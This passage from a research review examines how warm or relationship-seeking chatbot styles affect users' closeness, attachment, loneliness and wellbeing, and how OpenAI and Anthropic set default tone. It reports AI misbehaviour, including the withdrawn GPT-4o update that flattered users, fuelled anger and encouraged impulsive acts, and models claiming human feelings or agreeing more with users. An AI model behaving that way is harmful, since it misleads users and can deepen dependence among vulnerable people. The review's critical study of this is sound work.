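| Personal | Face to face | 5.10 | 7% |
| Personal | Chat | 5.72 | 16% |

Students disclosed more often in chat regardless of what their partner said, but their disclosures were more intimate only when the partner had told personal stories. Text therefore seems to amplify intimacy in a conversation rather than create it. If this also applies to chatbots, text alone should not create much intimacy with a friendly program that never mentions anything personal.

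The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference in perceived intimacy between the two groups who heard personal stories narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .07), although the overall interaction was significant. Coders rated the students' disclosures from 1 to 5, and the average was only 1.07. Any score above 1 counted as more intimate, so many of these disclosures may have been only mildly personal.

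Jiang and colleagues suggest that the effect could reinforce itself, as each partner overestimates the intimacy of the other's disclosure and responds with a more intimate one. They could not test this because one side of every conversation was scripted. *Self-disclosure and liking in computer-mediated communication* (2017) supports only part of the explanation. It links disclosure to liking through the receiver's belief that the relationship prompted the disclosure, but this belief did not lead the receiver to disclose in return.

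A simpler reason people may disclose more online is that they ask each other more direct questions. *An Experimental Test of Processes Underlying Self-Disclosure in Computer-Mediated Communication* (2009) compared 81 mixed-sex pairs who talked face to face, by text, or by computer with visual cues. Pairs disclosed more by computer than face to face, and the visual cues made no difference. Of the four explanations tested, including control over self-presentation, only direct questioning accounted for the extra disclosure.

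This explanation applies easily to chatbots, which can ask personal questions without embarrassment. It also suggests that a question such as "How did your family react?" may draw people out more than a compliment or an emoji would.

### Questions that become more personal

Psychologists often study closeness in the laboratory with the Fast Friends Procedure, which Arthur Aron and colleagues published in 1997. Two strangers take turns answering the same questions, which become increasingly personal. Both partners answer every question, so when one discloses something, the other does too.

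Kleinert and colleagues adapted this procedure for their experiments, using prepared answers to either small-talk or emotional questions. When students thought their partner was human, closeness rose by 0.99 to 1.33 points on a nine-point scale, depending on the type of question and who had written the answers. The average final rating was 4.17 after emotional questions and 4.06 after small talk, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

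Exchanging answers may therefore create some closeness even when the subject is trivial. But every student both wrote and read answers, so the experiment could not separate the effects of writing and reading. Ratings might also have risen because the partner became more familiar.

Kleinert and colleagues also found that students disclosed slightly more when their partner did (a correlation of 0.18). But the link between students' own disclosure and closeness was too weak to distinguish from chance (0.12). Reis and Shaver's account predicts a stronger link when a partner responds to what someone discloses. The prepared answers could not do this, which may explain the weak link.

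Youngme Moon, who helped develop the social actors thesis, reported in 2000 that people disclosed more to a computer that first disclosed something about itself. The computer talked about its own hardware, so it did not have to pretend to be human. The result fits the thesis and suggests that a machine can prompt people to reciprocate, but it needs a modern replication because Heyselaar could not reproduce the politeness effect from the same line of research.

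### Closeness after five minutes

People can begin to feel close through text very quickly. In *Digital connection, real bonding*, Fini, Era and colleagues (2025) had pairs of strangers chat for up to five minutes about a word such as "fate" or "canoe". In another session, the same participants wrote alone about a word, believing that someone else was doing the same and that they would read each other's text later. They could not use emoticons in either session.

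The first experiment analyzed data from 63 people. On a six-point scale of overlapping circles, closeness averaged 3.37 after chatting and 1.95 after writing alone. Participants also placed figures representing themselves and their partner closer together after a chat. A real exchange evidently matters more than knowing that someone else is typing.

People who chatted read a stranger's words and received replies to their own, while those who wrote alone did neither. The result therefore does not show whether the replies had to fit what the person had written or whether reading any message would have been enough.

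Fini and colleagues expected abstract topics to bring people closer when the partner contributed a lot, because people need each other's help to work out what a word like "fate" means. A second experiment, with 129 people, did not support this. In both experiments, people felt closer when they found the chat more pleasant. In the second, they also clearly felt closer when they thought the other person had contributed more. These are correlations, and someone who already likes a partner may rate that partner's contribution more generously.

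The absence of emoticons shows that people do not need them to begin to feel close, although participants could still be friendly in words. Two people can discuss an abstract topic such as fate without revealing anything about themselves, so the lack of a difference does not show that personal questions are unimportant.

### A relational chatbot

Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (*Can humans feel connected to AI?*, 2026) tested Reis and Shaver's account on chatbots. In their first experiment, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes about anything they liked with one of three versions of a chatbot. The relational version had instructions to be warm, empathic and human-like. The non-relational version kept to facts and tasks and avoided emotional language. The third used the model's default style.

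People felt closer to the relational chatbot than to the default or non-relational versions, and found it more human-like and more empathic. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* that the default version performed much like the non-relational one.

That similarity is surprising if, as Yazan and colleagues suggested, chatbots are already warm enough by default. Closeness may have more room to rise than trust. The relational instructions also called for more than friendly phrases, so they may have changed the conversation more than the greetings and emoji in the quiz did.

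In the second experiment, 158 people talked to the relational or the non-relational version. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or deeper ones adapted from the Fast Friends Procedure. The relational style again made people feel closer. Deep questions had only an indirect effect, which Telari and colleagues describe as a chain:

deeper questions → more self-disclosure → greater perceived responsiveness → greater closeness

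Reis and Shaver's account predicts this order. A deep question gives the user a reason to confide in the chatbot, which then has something to respond to. Small talk offers fewer chances for this, however friendly the chatbot is.

The experiment gives stronger evidence for the first step in the chain, from question depth to disclosure, than for the later steps. The researchers assigned people to deep or shallow questions, but they did not control how responsive the chatbot seemed. Someone who felt close to it for another reason, such as its humour, might also have rated it as more understanding. The participants were mostly young adults, and each had a single conversation, so the results concern a momentary feeling and not a lasting bond.

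### Warm wording and replies that fit

Telari and colleagues' experiments do not show whether warm wording is enough to create closeness. A chatbot told to be empathic will probably also pay more attention to what the user has said. One told to keep to facts may ignore the personal part of a message, which makes its reply a poor fit as well as a cold one. The difference between two replies to the person with the driving test shows the problem:

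- "Thank you so much for sharing that with me! You're doing great."
- "You've now got two problems, the test and what you told your family. Which one is worrying you more?"

Both replies are invented. The first is full of warmth markers but could follow almost any confession. The second contains no praise, sympathy or emoji, but it shows that the chatbot has taken in both parts of the story. Reis and Shaver's account suggests that the second might make the person feel more understood. The first might still make them feel more cared for, and both feelings contribute to perceived responsiveness.

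Prepared answers still raised closeness in Kleinert and colleagues' studies, so some closeness can develop without replies tailored to the user. But those answers contained personal stories, which an ordinary assistant does not have. In *Personalized to Persuade*, references to a user's job or hobbies made a neutral assistant seem warmer, which suggests that tailoring can partly replace friendly wording.

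Support also matters when people share something pleasant. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner who was either supportive or less supportive. The partner's style affected how people felt afterwards, whether they believed the partner was a chatbot or a human. A supportive reply to good news normally has to acknowledge the news, so this experiment also does not separate the effect of wording from the effect of how well the reply fits what the person said.

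An experiment could test whether warm wording is enough to create closeness or whether people also need to feel understood. Some users would get replies written for their own messages, and others would get replies taken from somebody else's conversation, with a warm and a plain version of each. If warm wording is enough, the mismatched warm replies should create nearly as much closeness as the matched ones. If people need to feel understood, the mismatched warm replies should create much less, because users should soon notice that the sympathetic wording has nothing to do with them.

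### Testing idealisation and feedback

Neither Telari and colleagues nor Kleinert and colleagues tested whether people idealise a chatbot or whether a feedback loop develops. Users may give a high closeness rating simply because the conversation was pleasant, so the rating is not evidence of idealisation. Testing for idealisation would require comparing what users believe about a chatbot with how it behaves. For example, after a short friendly chat, users could predict how the chatbot would handle a criticism or a question it cannot answer. If they idealise it, their predictions should be too favourable, and more so than after chatting with a plainer version.

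Researchers could test the feedback loop by comparing a chatbot that adapts freely to the user with one kept at a constant level of warmth, which would break the loop. The steering vectors that Kirk and colleagues used might keep warmth constant, since users' requests barely affect a steered model's manner. If feedback matters, messages between the user and the adaptable chatbot should grow steadily warmer on both sides, and users should end up feeling closer to it than to a chatbot that started equally warm but never changed.

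## Attachment over weeks of use

Most experiments on closeness to chatbots last a few minutes, but Walther's theory is mainly about what happens later. He expected people who communicate by text to grow closer as they exchange more messages, as the computer groups did when he and Burgoon followed them for several weeks. If this also applies to chatbots, closeness should grow with repeated use. It may not apply, because a chatbot may have little left to reveal after the first few conversations, while two people can keep learning about each other for months.

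People can also keep returning to a chatbot without feeling close to it. The table illustrates five states that are easy to confuse, using the example of an invented woman who talks to a chatbot every evening.

| State | Meaning | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary closeness | Feeling close during a conversation or just after it | She feels that tonight's chat brought them closer |
| Habit | Acting from routine, with little thought | She opens the app whenever she sits down after dinner |
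| Liking | Enjoying the conversations | She finds the chatbot fun to talk to |
| Wanting | Feeling driven to have the next conversation | She thinks about it at work |
| Attachment | A lasting bond with one particular partner | She is upset when the chatbot is unavailable, and a different one won't do |

Addiction researchers have found that liking and wanting, which usually go together, can separate. A gambler may feel a strong urge to play while enjoying the game less and less. Kirk and colleagues tested whether a sociable chatbot could produce a milder version of this effect.

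### A trial with five strengths of relationship-seeking

In 2025, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the same model, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomly assigned the topic (the person's own emotional life or UK policy debates) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

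A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session and answered more questions roughly a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or short study, so comparisons between the two are weaker evidence than comparisons within either.

The main analysis compared the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. The table shows the average differences on scales from 0 to 100. These cover the whole trial, except for future companionship, where the difference is from the end of the trial.

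| Rating | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 |
| Perceived understanding | +10.34 |
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Reliance | +2.71 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.47 |
| Helpful | No reliable difference |

The measure of perceived understanding combined feeling connected to the AI, feeling understood by it, and sensing that it was aware of one's thoughts and feelings. It is therefore close to perceived responsiveness. Reliance here means that people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, or said they had used its information or advice. Nobody checked whether that advice was right, so the trial provides no evidence about overreliance.

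These differences probably overstate the effect of making an ordinary assistant friendlier. Half of the comparison comes from models that the researchers made more reserved than the original, while the median 2025 chatbot already leaned slightly towards relationship-seeking.

### How the effects changed over the month

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk by 62%, to about 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking models, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from people getting used to the relationship-avoiding models, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. Helpfulness ratings did not show this pattern, which suggests that the novelty of the models' manner wore off but the usefulness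 of their answers did not.

Perceived understanding also fell over four weeks of almost daily contact, by 1.7 points a week on average and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking models. This contradicts the prediction from text research. The relationship-seeking models still made people feel more understood over the month as a whole.

Separation distress, by contrast, rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking models. The measure was agreement with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. That timing fits attachment, since people may notice a bond only when it is about to end, but it also fits regret at the end of an enjoyable, paid routine. However, pay and routine were the same for every version,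 so they cannot easily explain why the relationship-seeking models caused more sadness than the reserved ones.

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and interest in future companionship all peaked at the moderate relationship-seeking setting, λ = 0.5. People also liked the strongest version less. Kirk and colleagues suggest that open displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off when they go beyond what people expect from a machine. The median 2025 chatbot was already closer to the moderate setting than to either extreme.

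The researchers also looked for a sign of attachment outside the questionnaires. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. In the four-week study, 44% said goodbye, and their average separation distress was 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left immediately. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye after a single session.

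Goodbyes are an ambiguous sign of attachment, though. People said goodbye most often to moderately relationship-seeking models, but they also did so often with the most reserved model, and overall the sociable and reserved versions did not differ reliably. Of the people who said goodbye to the most reserved model, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some may have said goodbye out of politeness and received a cold reply.

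For some outcomes, the topic of conversation mattered more than the chatbot's manner. Discussing emotional subjects instead of politics raised comfort with self-disclosure by 6.66 points and reliance by 8.61 points, the latter about three times the effect of relationship-seeking. Both gaps widened during the month. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had little effect, although people noticed the memory. This is some evidence against the idea that people were forming a bond that depends on shared history, since such a bond should be stronger when the partner remembers that history.

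### Wanting without liking

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting moved in different directions. Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, then used these estimates to sort people into four groups. They measured liking with daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was, and wanting with weekly measures of separation distress.

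| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat falling liking with rising wanting as a possible early sign of dependency. To express how much relationship-seeking increased it, they used a measure from epidemiology called the number needed to harm:

N = 1 / (R₁ − R₀)

R₁ is the share of people with this profile among those who had a relationship-seeking model, and R₀ is the share among those who had a relationship-avoiding one. N was 23, so for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show the profile. The shares were roughly 25% and 21%, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Comparing emotional topics with political ones also gave an N of 23. Comparing people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional topics with people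 who had neither gave an N of 11.

The estimate needs careful reading because the dependency profile depends on whether ratings rise or fall, not on how high they are. Suppose one person's liking for the chatbot falls from 80 to 77 while another's rises from 55 to 58, and both become 3 points sadder at the end of each week. Only the first person fits the profile, despite still liking the chatbot far more.

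Ratings of the sociable models started high and fell, while ratings of the reserved ones started low and rose. About 68% of participants became sadder over the month. Some of the extra cases could therefore come from the fading novelty of a sociable manner, without any increase in the number of people whose wanting grew. The comparison of models also used a one-sided test (p = .025), and the p-value would be about .05 in a two-sided test.

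Sadness at an ending is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since a person can be sad that a holiday is over without feeling driven to book another. The increase in people's intention to seek AI companionship is closer to what addiction researchers mean by wanting, and this increase did not appear a month after a single session. But people were only reporting what they intended to do, and the researchers did not track whether they did it.

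### Wellbeing, and what the treatment contained

If people become more attached to a chatbot because it improves their lives, the attachment may not be a concern. The relationship-seeking models lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation, by 2.53 points, but this advantage shrank over the month. They made no detectable difference on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero (95% confidence interval ±0.05 standard deviations), so a substantial average benefit or harm over four weeks is unlikely.

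People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, the politics group had improved and the emotional-topics group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed a benefit they could have had from other conversations, and were not directly harmed. This interpretation depends on comparing the two studies, and people were not randomly assigned between them.

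None of these effects can be attributed to warm wording alone, because the relationship-seeking models' replies also included claims of human experiences, attempts to form a closer bond and more agreement with users. Users perceived these models as remembering more than the reserved models, by 13.2 points, even when they had no memory. An assistant whose warmth is limited to "Great question!" and an emoji might produce much less attachment, or none.

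### Other randomised trials

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* mentions a 28-day trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT. They assigned each person to one mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The chatbot's manner varied only between the two voices, so the trial did not test warm wording in text.

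Voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and emotional dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Participants chose how much to talk beyond what the trial required, so findings about heavy users are correlational. Personal topics made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to lower their emotional dependence. This seems to conflict with Kirk and colleagues, who found that emotional topics increased reliance. But the comparison groups differ, because people can turn to personal matters in open-ended chat and mostly can't in a policy debate.

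In a much larger experiment in France, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants and that people rated the conversations themselves as pleasant.

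The size of the experiment makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the effects could still be small. The researchers' plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), called for a sample large enough to detect a change of only 0.06 standard deviations. Participants chose their own chatbot, reported how often they had used it, and kept the conversations private, so the experiment cannot show whether a warmer chatbot does more harm than a plainer one.

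It also cannot show that the harm came from the AI rather than from thinking about one's problems every day. The plan lists both rumination and the replacement of human company as possible mechanisms, and a group that kept a daily diary would have helped to separate them. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a smaller study that did include such a group. Students texted a chatbot, texted another student or kept a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, although the chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners. Students were more likely to return the empathy when their partner was a person, and the researchers suggest that people may need to give care as well as receive it.

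Other experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness, at least briefly. In one described by Knowledge at Wharton, a 15-minute conversation with a helpful but not empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness a little, and a conversation with one that was also empathetic, friendly and upbeat reduced it more. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, people who used a companion chatbot over a week felt less lonely after each use. These findings need not contradict the French result. Someone could feel better after every conversation and still be lonelier by the end of the month if the conversations replaced time with friends.

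The purpose of the program may matter too. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) studied 1,964 Mexican women with psychological distress and gave some of them an AI-powered mental health app. Over six months, the mental health of women given the app improved by 0.3 standard deviations compared with those who did not get it. The app was built to treat distress, so the result does not extend to general chatbots, but it shows that months of contact with an AI system need not leave people worse off.

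### Surveys of people who chose a companion

People who seek out companion chatbots may become more attached than people whom researchers assign to one. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the platform, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship.

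People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used them intensively or disclosed a great deal, though intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and also had lower wellbeing, but the researchers found no evidence that companionship use changed the link between having less social support and lower wellbeing. The title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than a single survey allows, since unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot.

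The survey's measure of intensity doesn't clearly separate habit from attachment. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, lists the measure's seven items, which include daily time spent with chatbots, whether they are part of the person's routine, and whether the person would be sorry if chatbots were no longer available. Average agreement with the last of these was 5.01 out of 7. A high total could come from someone who is attached to a character or from someone who plays with several characters every day for fun.

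Following users over time gives a better idea of the order of events. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them. Among the 331 still using the platform, the number whose descriptions of the relationship involved companionship rose from 173 to 217. This fits the prediction that closeness grows with contact.

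However, another 108 people had stopped using the platform, and those who had used it less intensively were more likely to stop. If people who never warm to a chatbot leave, studying only those who remain will make it seem that chatbot relationships deepen. Kirk and colleagues kept nearly everyone in their trial, including people who would have lost interest, which may be one reason they found that perceived understanding declined.

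Users whose engagement stayed high had slightly lower wellbeing at the follow-up, and this went with spending less time with people in person. The indirect effects were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey, so they could not tell which came first. A 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), looked at both directions. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and that doing so predicted greater loneliness later.

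*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Reddit posts of people who used companion chatbots with those of similar people who did not. Users came to express more emotion and wrote more about other people, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicide. The matched groups may still have differed in ways that their posts did not show, such as a recent bereavement.

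Few of the studies that lasted for weeks can say anything about style.

| Study | Length | Randomly assigned | Did style vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking, topic, memory | Yes, along with claims and agreement |
| MIT and OpenAI trial | 4 weeks | Text or voice, topic | Only between the two voices |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Daily personal conversations or none | No |
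| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | One survey | Nothing | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 12 months | Nothing | No |

### Grief after an update

Companies sometimes change a chatbot's manner overnight, which lets researchers study how users react to losing the old one. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied two such changes. In February 2023, an update to the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was reportedly less sycophantic and which users found colder.

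The team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts expressing this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

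The ChatGPT case is more relevant to warmth because users of a general assistant mourned a change in its manner. But GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in other ways, and people who lose a tool they depend on for work also complain. The figures are shares of posts, not users, so they could rise because upset people posted more often or because new people joined the forum to protest. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are unusually heavy users and that their word choice does not amount to a diagnosis. He expects average users to react less strongly.

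Earlier interviews are consistent with this. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of research on altered or lost AI companions, includes a Norwegian study that followed 25 Replika users. When updates or technical faults changed how the chatbot behaved, users lost trust in it and grieved for the relationship, and some gave it up.

### Whether "attachment" is the right word

Grief suggests a bond, but psychologists disagree about whether that bond is attachment. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues of 12 studies on robots and chatbots. The reviewers applied the strict definition from attachment theory, in which a bond has four functions: the person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them for comfort when distressed, gains confidence from them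 to explore the world, and feels distress at separation.

Impram and colleagues concluded that the studies establish neither attachment in this sense nor a distinct addiction. Wanting company or reassurance from a chatbot is not enough for either. An addiction would mean losing control over use, or continuing despite serious harm. The records of the review's original search did not survive, so the team rebuilt the set of studies and describes it as incomplete. The review also covers work only up to 2025, so it leaves out De Freitas's paper on grief.

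In the working paper *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, which the HBS AI Institute summarises, De Freitas argues instead that attachment theory already explains these relationships, because they draw on the psychological systems people use to give and receive care. Dolan mentions a finding that fits this view. People who worry about rejection in their human relationships reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they saw the AI as human-like. But worrying about rejection can affect how someone uses a chatbot without leading them to form an attachment bond with it.

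The dispute is partly about definitions and partly about measurement. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines the term as a one-way emotional bond, a definition many users of AI companions would meet, while *What is Digital Attachment?* proposes a separate concept for lasting bonds with responsive technology. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that questionnaires on AI dependence may mix emotional and practical dependence. A programmer who cannot finish a project during an outage might get the same score as a widower who misses his evening conversation with a chatbot.

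Testing each of the four functions separately would help more than another general questionnaire. Kirk and colleagues measured distress at separation with one question, and the increase they found in intended companionship is loosely related to the wish for closeness. They did not test the other two functions. The experiments below are suggestions.

| Function | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Staying close | Offer regular users several equally capable chatbots and see whether they return to their own |
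| Comfort in distress | After a stressful task, compare talking to one's own chatbot with talking to an unfamiliar one that writes in the same style |
| Confidence to explore | See whether access to the chatbot makes people more willing to try something difficult, such as joining a club |
| Distress at separation | Pause access for a few days and compare the reaction with a pause in a favourite game |

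The unfamiliar chatbot with the same style is the most informative comparison. If it comforts people just as well, they value a kind of conversation rather than being attached to a particular chatbot. Researchers could then repeat the tests after people had spent weeks with either a warm or a plain chatbot that made the same claims about itself and agreed with users as much. A difference between the groups would show that warm wording itself contributes to attachment, which the trial by Kirk and colleagues could not show.

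## How warm a general assistant should be by default

The developer of a general assistant has to choose its default tone without knowing whether a user's next message will be about a spreadsheet or a death in the family. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that no single default could suit them all.

### The case for warmth

The simplest argument for a warm default is that users like it. People were more satisfied with the friendly chatbot in the embassy task, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial found the relationship-seeking models more engaging and likeable. OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after users complained that it felt cold, according to ARY News' *OpenAI adds warmth and emoji sliders to ChatGPT personalization* (2025).

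However, users can like a tone without benefiting from it. Participants in Kirk's trial did not find the sociable models more helpful, and they liked the most sociable version less than the moderate one. Complaints are also a poor guide to what most users want, because people who are happy with a new tone have little reason to write about it.

Another argument is that warmth helps people in distress to speak. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who is still grieving for their father after a year and thinks their friends are tired of hearing about it. The recommended reply sympathises, suggests a support group or a journal, and offers to listen. OpenAI rejects a reply that offers condolences and then tells the user to either keep dwelling on the death or move on. Someone who received that reply might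 well not mention their grief again.

The evidence that warmth helps people speak is weaker than the example suggests. In Kirk's trial, relationship-seeking AI made people only slightly more comfortable sharing personal information, and asking good questions may help more than kind phrases. The argument also supports warmth towards a grieving user, which a developer could provide without making the assistant effusive during routine tasks such as editing a spreadsheet.

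Defenders of a warm default can reply that practical requests often hide distress. OpenAI also gives an example of this, in which a user who has lost their job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy rope. But the reply OpenAI rejects already offers sympathy for the user's difficulties before naming places that sell rope. A warmer default would not have fixed it, because the model failed to detect that the user might be in danger.

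Coldness also has drawbacks. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, the coldest chatbot frustrated people most, and some participants in Kirk's trial felt worse about the most reserved model after saying goodbye to it. A neutral tone can also make unwarranted agreement look impartial. But these drawbacks may come from curtness, or from losing a friendlier manner that people had got used to. Ratings of the reserved models rose during Kirk's trial, so people may adapt to an assistant that is plain from the start. The drawbacks of coldness are a reason for an assistant to be polite and attentive, but they don't show that it should praise every question.

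### The case for restraint

Critics of warm defaults argue that short-term preferences are misleading, and their best-known example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the model was clearly behaving badly. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

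Before release, automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The company blamed a combination of training changes, including its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

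The episode shows that users can approve of a model that serves them badly, but it is weaker evidence against warmth, because the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Its stance had changed as well as its tone. In Kirk's trial, the sociable models' lead in engagement shrank over time but did not disappear, so first impressions account for only part of people's preference for a sociable manner.

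Another argument for restraint is that users did not choose to be influenced. Someone who asks which animal first recognised itself in a mirror wants a fact, and has not agreed to a style that may make a wrong answer easier to accept. Few participants in Yazan and colleagues' quiz mentioned the chatbot's warmth, so people may not notice or guard against its influence.

But every tone influences users, even a neutral one, and no developer can ask for their consent before the assistant's first word. The developer may not have fully chosen the influence either. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside OpenAI, attributes model behaviour partly to design decisions and partly to how those decisions generalise, sometimes in unintended ways. Developers therefore can't be expected to find a tone that has no influence, but this doesn't excuse a developer who knows that a style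 makes users check the assistant's answers less and keeps it because users enjoy it.

The last argument is that some users bear more of the risk than others. Zhang and colleagues found that people with little social support were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and some of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models lost more accuracy when users were sad. Among 500 million users, a style that harmed one in a thousand would harm 500,000 people, even if the average user noticed nothing.

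The same calculation applies to benefits, and lonely or distressed people may have the most to gain from a kind reply. Much of the evidence about vulnerable users is also correlational. A developer could protect vulnerable users separately instead of making the assistant more reserved for everyone. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) does this for one group, introducing separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. But loneliness is much harder to identify than age, so a default still has to be reasonably safe for people the developer can't identify as vulnerable.

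### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the assistant should by default sound "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend". It should be courteous and interested but should not assume closeness. A cheerful "Yo!" with an emoji is too casual a reply to "Hello", but it is fine for a user who opens with "yooooooooo".

OpenAI is stricter about stance. The assistant may empathise with a user's reasons for holding a view, but it should not change its answer to agree with the user or tell white lies. If a user who has cheated asks whether their girlfriend will forgive them, the assistant should not promise that she will. Under its mental health guidance, the assistant should likewise acknowledge the user's feelings without confirming a delusion.

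Another rule forbids the assistant from building relationships that weaken a user's desire or capacity for human ones. The assistant can offer to talk with someone who feels lonely, but it should not say that it wishes it could hold them or that talking to them makes it happy.

OpenAI says that the assistant should not pretend to have feelings, but one of its recommended replies is hard to reconcile with that. When a user calls the assistant their favourite AI, OpenAI recommends a reply that says "it means a lot" and looks forward to "many more conversations together". It rejects a plainer reply that the compliment means little to a language model. The recommended reply hints at a feeling and at a continuing bond, two of the ingredients that Kirk and colleagues included in relationship-seeking.

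OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some rules are easier to override than others. Tone can shift with the context, but truthfulness and objectivity should change only if someone explicitly asks. A user who chats casually can therefore get a casual assistant without getting a more agreeable one. Neither users nor outside developers can switch off the rule about human relationships.

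OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later revisions of the Model Spec. The December 2025 revision added the principles for teenagers. The August 2026 revision clarified how the assistant should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. The notes mention no change to the colleague-like default.

In the new constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic lists warmth and directness among the traits it hopes Claude will have, and instructs Claude not to flatter people or tell white lies. Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. Claude may also give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of it. The endorsement test suits the problem of influence that users didn't choose, because a user who learned that compliments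 had made them less careful would probably not endorse the effect. But the test is difficult to apply during a conversation, when the model has to guess what the user would think later.

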